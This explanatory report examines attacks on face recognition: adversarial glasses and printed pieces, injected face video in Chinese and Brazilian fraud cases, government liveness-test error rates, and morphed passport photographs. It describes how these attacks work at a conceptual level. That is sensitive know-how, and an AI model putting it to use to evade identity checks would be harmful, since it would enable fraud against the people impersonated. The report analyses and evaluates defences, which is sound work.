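In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers in which researchers moved the patterns onto hats, stickers, masks and makeup, or projected them as light. They note that the 2016 frames did not work against later state-of-the-art models. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) adds medical bandages, which give the wearer an ordinary reason to have something on their face.

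Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the most worrying impersonation results in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They 3D-printed pieces that covered the eyes and nose, using public face recognition models to compute the shape and color. The computation started from the victim's features, estimated from a photograph, and stayed within the range of realistic faces. On three commercial recognition services, wearing the pieces raised volunteers' average similarity to the victim from at most 24 out of 100 to about 75 or more.

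They also tried two phones and two access-control systems. The pieces succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device, and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 on the others. On the first device, 33 attempts reached the similarity threshold of 70, but liveness detection stopped ten of those. With only ten attempts on each of the other devices, the difference between three successes and seven could easily be chance.

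These results show that some commercial devices accepted a false face, but not how much the computation contributed. The physical tests compared the finished pieces with bare faces. A plain print of the victim's eyes and nose would have been a better comparison, because it might also have raised the similarity.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a dodging attack on a commercial face-recognition camera without any knowledge of its model. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths, and its screen showed a pattern computed on three public models. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face does not explain the result.

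The version without the smoothness term did worse on the camera, at 48%. The researchers had expected smoothness to matter less because a screen can display sharp color changes that a printer would blur. Each method had 125 trials but only five participants, so even the 56% is a rough estimate for other people. The volunteers were also authorized users making the camera reject them. That would rarely help a criminal at a locked door, so the result matters more for cameras that search for wanted people.

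A newer method puts the pattern in front of the face instead of on it. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a 19th-century stage illusion to reflect an image into the space between the person and the camera. The method had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models and evaded software meant to detect presentation attacks.

### From the laboratory to the street

Most of this evidence comes from controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues cite 26 studies that photographed wearers in laboratories and only four that tested complete systems, such as phones, in less controlled settings.

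An attack can work much better in simulation than on real people. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed simple patterns of stripes and chevrons, then used an AI image generator to add them to photographs. The best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26%. When they painted it on 20 real people, average accuracy was 80%, compared with 99.5% for bare faces and 95% for a random pattern.

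The models also varied widely around the average. One older model recognized the painted faces only 49% of the time, while all three models based on transformers, a newer design, stayed above 90%. Several participants reported that the paint stopped them from unlocking their phones, but the researchers did not measure how often. They suggest that phones use stricter thresholds, which would make dodging easier.

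Missing controls can make a pattern look more powerful than it is. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a gray forehead patch computed from one model's similarity scores, without gradients. Ten people wore the patch while walking toward a camera. That model misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and a second model, not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

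A pattern would not normally work better on a model it was not designed for, but the second model seems to have been easy to fool. In a digital test, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face fooled it 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the computed patch. The researchers give no error rate for the same people walking without a patch. Results in daylight were similar to those indoors, although the researchers write in their list of limitations that the trial took place only indoors.

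The effect of distance is harder to assess because Kaznacheev and colleagues report one rate for the whole walk, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues average their main results over two distances. A pattern that works at a door might blur into plain gray when viewed from across a street.

Success rates per video frame can also mislead. Suppose a street camera captures 20 frames of a wanted person and raises an alert if any one of them matches. If the frames were independent, a pattern that works in 97% of frames would get the wearer past all 20 only 54% of the time. At 70% per frame, the chance would be below 0.1%. Neighboring frames tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chances would be higher, but still lower than the published per-frame rates. For impersonation, per-frame rates can understate the chance of success, because one accepted frame may be enough to open a door.

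### Why a thin record is hard to interpret

The people wearing the patterns in all of these experiments were researchers or volunteers, so the results do not show how often criminals try the method.

If criminals rarely use computed patterns, the simplest explanation is that they have easier options. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face usually hides identity more simply and effectively than their paint. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that high-quality makeup can be enough to impersonate someone. Fraudsters in China and Brazil have fed false video into face checks, which avoids the problems of printing and lighting.

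But an attack that worked might also leave no recognizable trace. When a wanted person evades a watchlist, the system records nothing unusual, because almost everyone on the street fails to match. A system that controls a door logs a failed match, as it would for someone standing in poor light. Sharif and colleagues designed their frames partly so that a wearer could blame the failure on error or chance.

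The lack of known cases is better evidence that impersonation is rare than that dodging is rare. The system logs a successful impersonation as an ordinary match, but a victim whose account has been emptied has a reason to complain. If the company has kept the photograph, an investigator can look at it, and a printed nose should stand out. Nobody complains about a person whom a watchlist camera failed to recognize, so even frequent dodging could go unreported.

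Saved photographs give investigators more to examine than payment records do, but people may not recognize the more discreet patterns. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, 301 participants judged whether pictures of eyeglass frames showed real designs or computer-generated ones. They marked 55% of the frames made for the physical attacks as computer-generated, but also 39% of the real designs. If one in every thousand pairs of glasses carried an attack pattern, reviewers with these error rates would raise about 700 false alarms for each attack pair they caught.

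The participants saw flat pictures of frames without a face, so a trained reviewer with the full photograph might do better. An operator could also run saved images through a second recognition model. Patterns that fool one model often fail to fool another, so a face that one model confidently matches and the other rejects would deserve a closer look, although a blurred photograph could cause the same disagreement.

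## Injected face video in Chinese tax fraud and Brazilian government accounts

An impostor wearing patterned glasses still has to appear in front of a camera that someone else controls. In remote identity checks, people use their own phones to open bank accounts or log in to government services, so an impostor can control the camera as well as the face. Criminals in China have exploited this by buying photographs, animating them to nod and blink, and sending the video to an app in place of the camera's output.

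### From the camera to the decision

In a typical remote check, an app opens the phone's camera and asks the user to look at it, and often to nod, blink or turn their head. The phone passes the images to the app, which sends them to a server. Liveness detection checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, and a face-recognition network compares the face with a stored photograph. The user must pass both tests and sometimes also enter a code sent by text message.

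Brazil's gov.br, the account people use for online public services, compares a new image of the user's face with a stored photograph from identity card, voter registration or driver's license records. GZH's *Biometria facial do gov.br falhou* (2026) explains that the two images must reach a minimum similarity. After many failed attempts in a day, the system blocks the user until the next day. Banks and gov.br also check that the face belongs to a live person, according to Superinteressante's *Como funciona o reconhecimento facial*.

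In a presentation attack, the criminal puts a false face in front of a working camera. Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy* reports that Brazilian police arrested a man accused of taping victims' photographs to dummies to get loans through banking apps. A newer version uses an AI-made video on a computer screen. Felipe Dias, who heads a Brazilian police cybercrime unit, says in Tarde's *Golpes com IA* that criminals can get past banks this way, though it is becoming harder.

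An injection attack occurs one stage later, between the camera and the app, where software supplies a prepared video as if the camera had just recorded it. Liveness detection often looks for physical signs of a presentation attack, such as glare from a screen or the edge of a photograph, which an injected video need not contain. An injected video may have other flaws, and an employee of a large Chinese bank told China National Radio in November 2026 that the bank's remote checks also examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth.

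Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, said in the same report that attackers usually have a real photograph of the victim, so a video made from it can pass the face comparison. Making the face seem alive is harder, but Zhang said AI video has become good at this, including at reproducing the colored reflections that some apps create by flashing the screen.

### False invoices in Shanghai

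In January 2021, Shanghai prosecutors announced they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for issuing false tax invoices through a shell company. The pair had operated since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. China's tax authority uses official invoices to track payments, so a false invoice can make a purchase that never happened look genuine.

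To issue the invoices, the group had to pass a face check on a government-run system. It bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. One suspect said that the phone's camera never started during the check and that the system received the video instead. This is unusually clear evidence of an injection attack because it comes from a participant.

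The false invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* wrongly describes this as the amount the pair made. If they had charged clients a hypothetical 2% of each invoice's value, they would have earned 10 million yuan.

Biometric Update also reports that the pair operated for less than two years. That could be consistent with a 2018 start if police stopped them well before the announcement, so the dates give only a rough idea of how long the fraud went undetected.

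### Operation Face Off

On May 13, 2025, Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group suspected of breaking into gov.br accounts. Officers carried out five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants across nine states, according to Brownpipe's AI-assisted summary of the police statement. Investigators said the suspects had simulated other people's facial features and gained full control of those people's accounts.

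The summary does not give the number of accounts. The widely repeated figure of about 3,000 appears in later commentary, including a newspaper column by Souza Júnior (2025), *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, and a security consultant's article in Empresas & Negócios (2025). Neither cites a source. The police may have supplied the figure elsewhere, but it is safer to treat it as a reported estimate.

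Souza Júnior says the group claimed leftover money held in dead people's names and took out loans in living people's names through the social security agency's app. It reportedly used manipulated videos and very realistic masks. The masks would be presentation attacks, but the videos could have been shown to a camera or injected. The case is therefore better evidence that false faces can pass a government's liveness detection than that criminals injected them. The evidence also consists of what investigators alleged at the time of the raids, before any trial.

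The consultant's article also describes a 2024 police operation in Brasília against a group that tried more than 550 times to break into bank accounts. The group reportedly moved about 110 million reais before the banks' internal audits stopped most of the fraud. It was also laundering money from other sources, so this figure, like the value of the Shanghai invoices, is not the amount stolen.

### Later Chinese cases

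In the largest of the later cases, police in Jiaozhou, a city within Qingdao, arrested 14 people. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that the suspects had bought names, identity numbers and photographs for 5 to 10 yuan per person. They turned the photographs into videos, then registered accounts on social media and short-video platforms using software that replaced the phone's camera feed with those videos. Buyers used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites, because a verified account can post more freely. The police have passed the case to prosecutors.

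Police seized more than 50,000 face videos. They say the group sold more than 80,000 accounts and made over 600,000 yuan. These figures are hard to reconcile with Xinhua's report that many accounts sold for 30 to 50 yuan. At those prices, 80,000 accounts would bring in 2.4 million to 4 million yuan, and buying the personal information would cost at most 800,000 yuan. The group may have sold many accounts for less or had other large costs, or police may not have traced all the money, since most of the trade was in cryptocurrency.

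The number of seized videos also does not show how many attacks succeeded. The group sold more accounts than police found videos, so it may have reused some videos or deleted others. Some of the seized videos may never have passed a facial recognition check.

Smaller cases suggest that a faked face video is often only one part of the theft. In Changsha, a student made face videos for fraud gangs that had tricked victims into installing remote-control software. The gangs supplied the victims' photographs and text-message codes, which the student used with the videos to reset payment passwords. 香港01's *用AI破解銀行人臉識別！內地大學生4個月盜刷5萬 專家教1招防範*, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, puts the thefts at just over 50,000 yuan in less than four months.

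A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud*. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. The source is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be inaccurate. The summary does not give the number of accounts he tried, so his success rate is unknown.

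China National Radio reported a Hangzhou case in which two people used false videos to log in to strangers' shopping accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents. They also passed identity checks on behalf of paying customers. The city's intermediate court found that they had violated many people's personal-information rights.

A Taiwanese indictment involves much larger losses. 陳 (2026), in *深偽影片破解人臉辨識 跨國詐團盜中國55人2億存款*, reports that a group allegedly used face videos to pass the identity check in China's digital yuan app, then linked victims' bank accounts to the app. The group took about 200 million Taiwan dollars from 55 people in China, an average of 3.6 million each. Prosecutors had indicted four people by early February 2026.

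### How the cases came to light

The table lists the reported details of how each fraud was discovered and how long it lasted. It also includes a Spanish case, the only one where the false face itself is known to have helped expose the fraud.

| Case | What exposed it | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai invoices | Not stated | From 2018; end date unclear |
| Operation Face Off | Police investigation; original lead not stated | Not stated |
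| Brasília bank accounts | Bank audits stopped most of the fraud | Not stated |
| Qingdao accounts | Police investigation; original lead not stated | Not stated |
| Changsha payments | Not stated | Under four months |
| Nanjing accounts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hangzhou shopping accounts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Digital yuan app | Tip to police about a rented apartment | Not stated; first raid in November 2024 |
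| Spanish certificates | Company reported suspicious requests | Not stated |

In Spain, police arrested a man accused of altering his face with AI during video calls to obtain digital certificates, which he could use to sign documents as someone else. He made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 people. The company that issued the certificates had already reported a series of suspicious requests when the software briefly failed and showed his real face, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). Police have not said how many attempts succeeded.

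An injected video that passes the check leaves much less to investigate, because the system logs it as an ordinary match. Even if the company keeps the video, a reviewer won't see a printed nose or strange glasses. Clumsy attacks that fail may not stand out either, since genuine gov.br users also fail because of cheap cameras, weight changes or age.

The phones used for verification may be better evidence of fraud than the faces. Spanish investigators linked more than 320 phone lines to 24 devices. A company that sees one phone verify 30 different people has good reason to investigate, even if every face looks perfect. To notice this, it has to keep device records and compare them across accounts. Criminals can make the pattern harder to see by using more phones.

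Otherwise, discovery often depends on a victim noticing. Someone whose photograph was used to verify a stranger's social media account loses no money and may never find out, and dead people cannot report that someone has claimed their savings. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent thefts from living people.

### Why police counts lag

In October 2026, Brazilian police searched seven addresses in a related case, an investigation of people who had posed as couriers delivering gifts or parcels. The suspects allegedly collected recipients' photographs and face scans, then took out car loans in their names. Estado de Minas' *MG* (2026) reports that a company linked to the group received more than 7.1 million reais in 2022 and 2023, so much of the activity was probably at least two and a half years old by the time of the searches. Police had identified only four fraudulent loans, worth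 about 453,000 reais, and were still looking for victims.

Court cases capture only a small share of fraud in Brazil. The Brazilian Public Security Forum, a research organization, estimates that 26.3 million people were scammed in the past year, according to Correio Braziliense's *Biometria facial* (2026). Police recorded 2.26 million frauds of all kinds in 2025, or about one for every 12 estimated victims. The periods may not match exactly, and one person can be defrauded several times, but the gap is large. The forum also estimates that more than 97% of reported frauds never reach the courts.

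Police categories don't isolate attacks on face checks either. Police in Brazil's Federal District recorded 139 crimes involving deepfakes (AI-altered images, video or calls) from January to July 2026. Correio Braziliense's *Deepfake* (2026) lists scams, pornography, threats and stalking among them. The category totals add up to 218, so some crimes fall into more than one category. A fake celebrity advertisement and a false face in a banking app could both count as fraud.

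Changes in policing also affect the numbers. The Federal Police ran about 300 operations against cybercrime in 2022 and has run more than 1,000 a year since 2024. Folha de Pernambuco reports in *Operações contra crimes cibernéticos subiram de 300 para mais de mil* that Gustavo Pires de Sá, a Federal Police officer, attributed the increase to a change of priorities. The increase is therefore poor evidence that cybercrime tripled.

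### What vendors' attack counts leave out

Companies that sell identity checks publish much larger and more recent figures. Serasa Experian reported blocking 2.86 million identity fraud attempts in Brazil in the first half of 2026, up 32.9% from a year earlier, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Golpe do sósia usa tecnologia para tentar burlar biometria*. The total covers all identity fraud, including false documents and personal details, and does not measure how many attempts succeeded.

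Like the imaginary bank's count of caught frauds, this total is consistent with very different detection rates. If Serasa blocked 99% of attempts, about 29,000 got through, but if it blocked half, 2.86 million did. Some of the blocked attempts may have come from genuine customers. The annual increase could reflect more fraud, more clients or a more sensitive detector.

The reported block rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an impostor fails nine times and gets into the victim's account on the tenth try, the vendor can truthfully report blocking 90% of attempts, even though the only account under attack was breached.

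Police figures can't fill in the missing number of successful attacks. The 80,000 accounts from Qingdao were successes on several platforms, and Xinhua does not report how many attempts failed on them. Dividing one country's or company's successes by another's blocked attempts would be meaningless. Measuring a true success rate requires a known set of attacks, as in a laboratory test of liveness detection.

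News reports sometimes overstate vendors' figures. Clients of CertiFace, a Brazilian vendor, have flagged about 3.6 million of the more than 140 million faces in its database for suspicious activity. The headline of iG's *Fraudes de identidade já envolvem 3,6 milhões de rostos no Brasil* (2026) presents these suspected cases as actual fraud. A flagged face could belong to a criminal, a victim whose photograph a criminal used, or an innocent customer. CertiFace's chief executive says that each institution that blocks a face helps protect all the others, but a mistaken block could also spread to other institutions.

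The percentages are also hard to check. Pires de Sá said that criminals use AI tools in 42.5% of Brazil's financial fraud. *Fatia dos deepfakes em fraudes sobe de 0,1% para 6,5%* (Dourado, 2026) later reported the same figure from a banking conference, along with a rise in deepfakes' share of fraud from 0.1% to 6.5%. The agreement between police and bankers does not confirm the 42.5% figure if both took it from the same source. Better detection could also cause a rise like the one in deepfakes' share. A company that recognized one deepfake in every 1,000 frauds could recognize 65 after buying a better detector, even if criminals had changed nothing.

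### Checking the phone and the camera

To stop injection, an app must establish where the images came from. It can look for signs that someone has modified the phone's operating system, that the "phone" is a program running on a server, or that other software has replaced the camera. On some phones, protected hardware can sign a statement about the state of the device, which the company's server then verifies. Brazilian institutions in the national strategy against corruption and money laundering included device controls in their 2025 proposals against digital fraud (ENCCLA, 2025).

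These checks are vulnerable because the attacker owns the phone. Zhang told China National Radio that cheap or modified devices cannot guarantee untampered data. A company that refused all such devices would also turn away honest people. Julia Abad of Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, told GZH that some people, especially older people, already lack a phone that works with gov.br's face check.

The server can examine the video more closely instead, but Zhang pointed out that running complex tests on every request is expensive. A company could run them only on requests that look risky, but attackers would then have more reason to make their phones look ordinary.

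A perfect device check would still stop only one kind of attack.

| What the criminal uses | Device and camera check | Liveness detection |
|---|---|---|
| False face shown to a real camera | Passes | Should catch it |
| Injected video | Should catch it | Has to find flaws in the video itself |
| Own face, chosen to resemble the victim's | Passes | Passes |
| Victim's own live face, obtained by a trick | May pass | Passes |

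Serasa Experian calls the third method the "lookalike scam". Criminals use face-comparison software to search collections of photographs, some of them stolen, for people who look like them, then attempt the check with their own live faces. A stricter similarity threshold would stop more of these criminals, but it would also reject more genuine customers who have aged since their official photograph was taken.

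For this reason, companies often add a check that does not depend on the face, such as a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. Taiwanese police said the digital yuan fraud worked partly because the app did not send one. A code would stop a criminal who had only a photograph, but the gangs in Changsha had stolen the codes too. In Brazil, another group used false faces to pass telecom companies' checks and take over victims' phone lines, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026). Any codes banks sent to those numbers would then have gone to the criminals.

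## What the US government's liveness tests measure

An app that can prove its images came from a real camera still needs liveness detection to reject photographs, screens and masks. Testing standards call this presentation attack detection. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products by having people attack them in a laboratory and counting how often the attacks worked.

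### Passive and active detection

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes passive and active detection. Passive detection analyzes an image or video already captured by the camera, typically using a neural network trained on real and false faces to score it. Active detection asks the user to respond in real time, such as by blinking or turning their head, and checks the response. This can expose a printed photograph, but someone wearing a mask can still turn their head when asked.

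The department uses the labels "active" and "passive" slightly differently in its tests. Its active track tests the whole image-capture process with live volunteers, while its passive track runs the software on samples collected earlier. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's entry in the active track requires no gestures. Differences in results between the tracks may therefore partly reflect the testing method.

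### The two error rates

Testers report two rates:

APCER = attacks accepted as live / attacks presented

BPCER = genuine users rejected as attacks / genuine users tested

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is one minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is a false positive rate. As with fraud detectors, moving the threshold usually lowers one and raises the other.

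The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity products, uses a different measure. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) count an attack as successful only if it passes both the liveness check and the face comparison.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The department's latest evaluation, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and 12 passive systems at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. Paravision (2026), one of the entrants, describes tests with 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A consisted of cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays. Class B attacks used masks and cutout photographs, and class C attacks needed specialized hardware or cost more.

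The department set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The BPCER threshold was 5%. The table shows how many systems met the thresholds, based on the March 2026 results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Threshold met | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | 2 | 8 |
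| Attacks accepted (APCER) | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Most of the passive systems rarely rejected genuine users but accepted too many attacks. The active systems accepted fewer attacks but rejected genuine users more often. Each company submitted one fixed configuration, so the results do not show whether more passive systems would have met both thresholds with stricter settings.

Paravision's passive system had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Idemia Public Security's system, the active one that met both thresholds, had rates of 3.3% and 4.8%. If one check in 1,000 were an attack, Idemia's system would reject about 50 genuine users for each attack it stopped, and Paravision's about five at most. Identy.io's system was the only one to accept no attacks, but it rejected 6% of genuine users. One active system came last in every category. According to Paravision, the second-best passive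 system had an APCER eight times as high as Paravision's, which would make it nearly 14%.

Incode, another entrant, explains that each of these APCERs is the error rate for the worst attack subtype in the worst class, not an average. In its example, a system that stops every attack of three subtypes but misses 13% of a fourth scores 13%. This makes sense for security, because a criminal who found the weak spot would keep using it. But picking the worst of many small samples also exaggerates the problem. Suppose a system misses 2% of attacks of each of ten subtypes, and testers try each subtype 50 times. There is a 56% chance that at least one subtype will succeed three or more times, giving a published rate of 6% or higher.

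More expensive attacks were not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that one passive system blocked every class C attack but did not meet the APCER threshold, so cheaper attacks must have gotten past it.

Products differed even more in an earlier evaluation, whose results came out in 2024. One system accepted 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median system accepted 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the active systems' individual BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met the department's 3% benchmark at the time.

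### What a perfect score means

Two active and two passive systems stopped all of the more than 1,200 attacks in the earlier evaluation. This is good evidence that they were hard to fool with those attacks, but their true APCERs could still have been above zero.

Let *p* be the true APCER. If the attacks are independent, the chance that a system stops all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

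(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 1,200 attacks, the bound is about 0.25%. At that rate, a gang that made 10,000 attempts would get past liveness detection about 25 times.

The bound is this low only if each system was tested against all 1,200 attacks. Testers can run the same stored samples through every passive system, but they have to repeat an attack in person for each active one. If 1,200 was the total for six active systems, each was tested against about 200, and the bound rises to 1.5%. The bound also covers a mixture of attack types, while a criminal may use only one. With ten types and 120 attempts at each, the bound for any single type is about 2.5%.

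Reusing the same masks or screens weakens the bound further. Suppose the testers make 12 masks and try each one 100 times. If success depends entirely on the mask, those 1,200 attempts count as only 12 independent trials. The bound is then 22%, meaning that up to 22% of masks made the same way might work.

In practice, lighting and movement also matter, so repeats add some information. A rough correction is

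effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of attempts per mask and ρ measures how alike the results for one mask are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even with ρ at only 0.1, the 1,200 attempts are worth about 110 independent ones, and the bound is 2.7%. A test in which every attack fails provides no way to estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. Testers should therefore report how many different masks, screens and impersonated people they used, as well as the number of attempts.

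### Attacks chosen beforehand

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms on stored images for NIST. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, screen replays and flexible silicone masks well, but some other kinds of attack produced high error rates with every algorithm. Public sources described every kind of attack, so developers could have prepared for all of them. If NIST had left out the attacks that were hard to detect, the same software would have looked much safer.

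A criminal can also learn from failed attempts, whereas testers who follow a fixed plan keep counting attacks that don't work. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) found that attackers might get past several research models by showing a false face 25 to 100 times. Repeated attempts also help against any commercial product with an APCER above zero. At 1.7% per attempt, 40 independent attempts give about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Locking an account after several failures protects one victim, but a criminal with thousands of stolen photographs can spread the attempts across many accounts.

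Results can also change between tests, so a buyer can't assume that one result will hold. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in the earlier evaluation, then had an APCER of 3.3% in the Rally. This does not show that the product got worse, because the company may have changed its software or settings and the testers may have used different attacks.

### Genuine users in poor light

Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems only on genuine users. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies on three phone models. The companies had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The last column gives the researchers' estimate for a typical system.

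| Conditions | Systems with BPCER below 3% on every phone | Estimated BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, no guidance | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone. The effect of automatic capture is less certain, because the researchers also used warmer, more frontal lighting when they tested it.

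These errors can weaken security indirectly. Nearly all users are genuine, so a bank that turns many of them away at night will be tempted to relax its threshold. It would then accept more attacks in good light too, and the APCER measured in a laboratory would no longer apply to the bank's system.

Errors also accumulate across the stages of an identity check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) describes a Homeland Security analysis of 3,024 combinations of liveness detection, face recognition and document checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing, and its laboratory also ran the low-light study. The median also reflects pairings of weak products that an informed buyer would avoid. But even three checks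 that each accept 90% of genuine users would together accept only about 73% if their errors were independent.

### Separate tests for injection

The Rally's three tracks covered matching a selfie to an identity document, checking the document, and detecting presentation attacks. None of them tested injection attacks. The international standard for testing liveness detection, ISO/IEC 30107-3, has the same limit. Its British edition, BSI's *Information technology. Biometric presentation attack detection. Testing and reporting*, covers only attacks at the capture device. A system with a perfect score could therefore accept an injected video like those criminals used in China.

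Europe published a specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, in late 2024. It was still the only one in operation in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027. Under the European specification, laboratories weight each attack by factors such as the time and expertise it requires, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). If an attack becomes easier, its weight can fall, and systems tested at a lower level must then withstand it.

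Fewer than a dozen companies have announced independent tests under the specification. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that Idemia's software stopped every attack in one such test, an evaluation of 900 attempts with ten types of injected material. If all 900 were independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.33% overall, or about 3.3% for each type if the laboratory tried them equally often. If the 900 included the evaluation's 300 genuine transactions, the bounds rise to 0.5% and 4.9%.

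Another laboratory spent 40 days looking for any injection method that would work against iProov's system and found none, according to Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*. A long search is closer to what a determined criminal does than a fixed list of attacks is. But its results are harder to summarize with a confidence bound, because attempts that build on one another are not independent trials.

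These tests examine one company's product at a time, and a company that fails has little reason to announce it. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports that, according to Veridas, a certified vendor, European financial institutions will need technology tested to the specification from July 10, 2027. Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* points out that the FIDO Alliance's face-verification rules address injection but do not require laboratory attacks of this kind.

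Nobody has a reliable count of injection attacks to compare with these results. Two Biometric Update articles cite the same 2026 market report, but one gives its forecast as more than 4 billion attacks by 2028 and the other as just over 300 million in 2028.

### What public tests add

Public tests give buyers information that certificates usually leave out. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* notes that iBeta, a widely used private laboratory, requires an APCER of 0% but often allows a BPCER of up to 15%, and publishes only that a product passed. The FIDO Alliance introduced two certification levels in 2021 that allowed up to 15% or 7% of attacks to succeed. Two products with the same certificate can therefore perform very differently. Paravision has an interest in praising a test in which it did well, but it is right that measured rates from the same test are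 more useful than certificates for comparing products.

Tests can also improve the products. Arun Vemury, a Homeland Security adviser, argues in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* that face recognition benefited from decades of independent government testing, while liveness detection has had much less. His argument is plausible, although better neural networks and more training data also improved face recognition.

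The Rally is less useful as a buying guide because the department publishes results under aliases, which companies can choose to reveal. Those with good scores have issued press releases, but a company with a bad score can stay silent and keep selling the product. A buyer has to ask each vendor whether it took part and under which alias.

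## Morphed passport photographs

A traveler who presents their own face at a passport gate will pass any liveness check. The gate compares that face with the photograph stored in the passport, so an attacker can falsify the photograph instead of disguising their face. A morph is a photograph blended from two people's faces so that either person can pass as its subject.

### How one photograph matches two people

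Morphing software marks corresponding points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes. It shifts both faces until the points meet at positions in between, then averages the colors. The result often has flaws that a careful forger retouches, such as a faint double edge around the iris. Newer AI image generators tend to leave fewer flaws.

A face-recognition network tends to give the morph a template between those of the two people. The two customers in the earlier example of similarity scores had templates (3, 4) and (4, −3), which score 0 against each other. A template halfway between them, (3.5, 0.5), scores 0.71 against each, just above the threshold of 0.70. People who look alike have templates that are closer together. If their templates score 0.3 against each other, the halfway template scores about 0.81 against both. Real scores would be lower, because a live photograph never matches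 a stored one perfectly.

The blend doesn't have to be equal. Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police said 30% of a second person's features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. An attacker can therefore make the photograph look mostly like the person who will hand it in.

More accurate face recognition has not solved the problem. A good network tolerates changes in a person's lighting, expression and age, and the same tolerance helps a morph to match. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) compared an ordinary algorithm with one designed to resist morphs. The ordinary one matched 39% of morphs to both people and wrongly rejected 1.2% of genuine pairs. The resistant one matched only 4.8% of morphs to both people but wrongly rejected 11.2% of genuine pairs, which would cause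 long queues at an airport. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that leading developers had greatly reduced their error rates on ordinary photographs in the seven years to May 2026, but their algorithms remained almost as vulnerable to morphs.

### Why the passport is genuine

Suppose a wanted man has an accomplice who has a clean record and is similar in age and appearance. The accomplice applies for a passport in his own name and submits a morph of their two faces. The clerk sees a photograph that resembles the applicant, and the office issues the passport.

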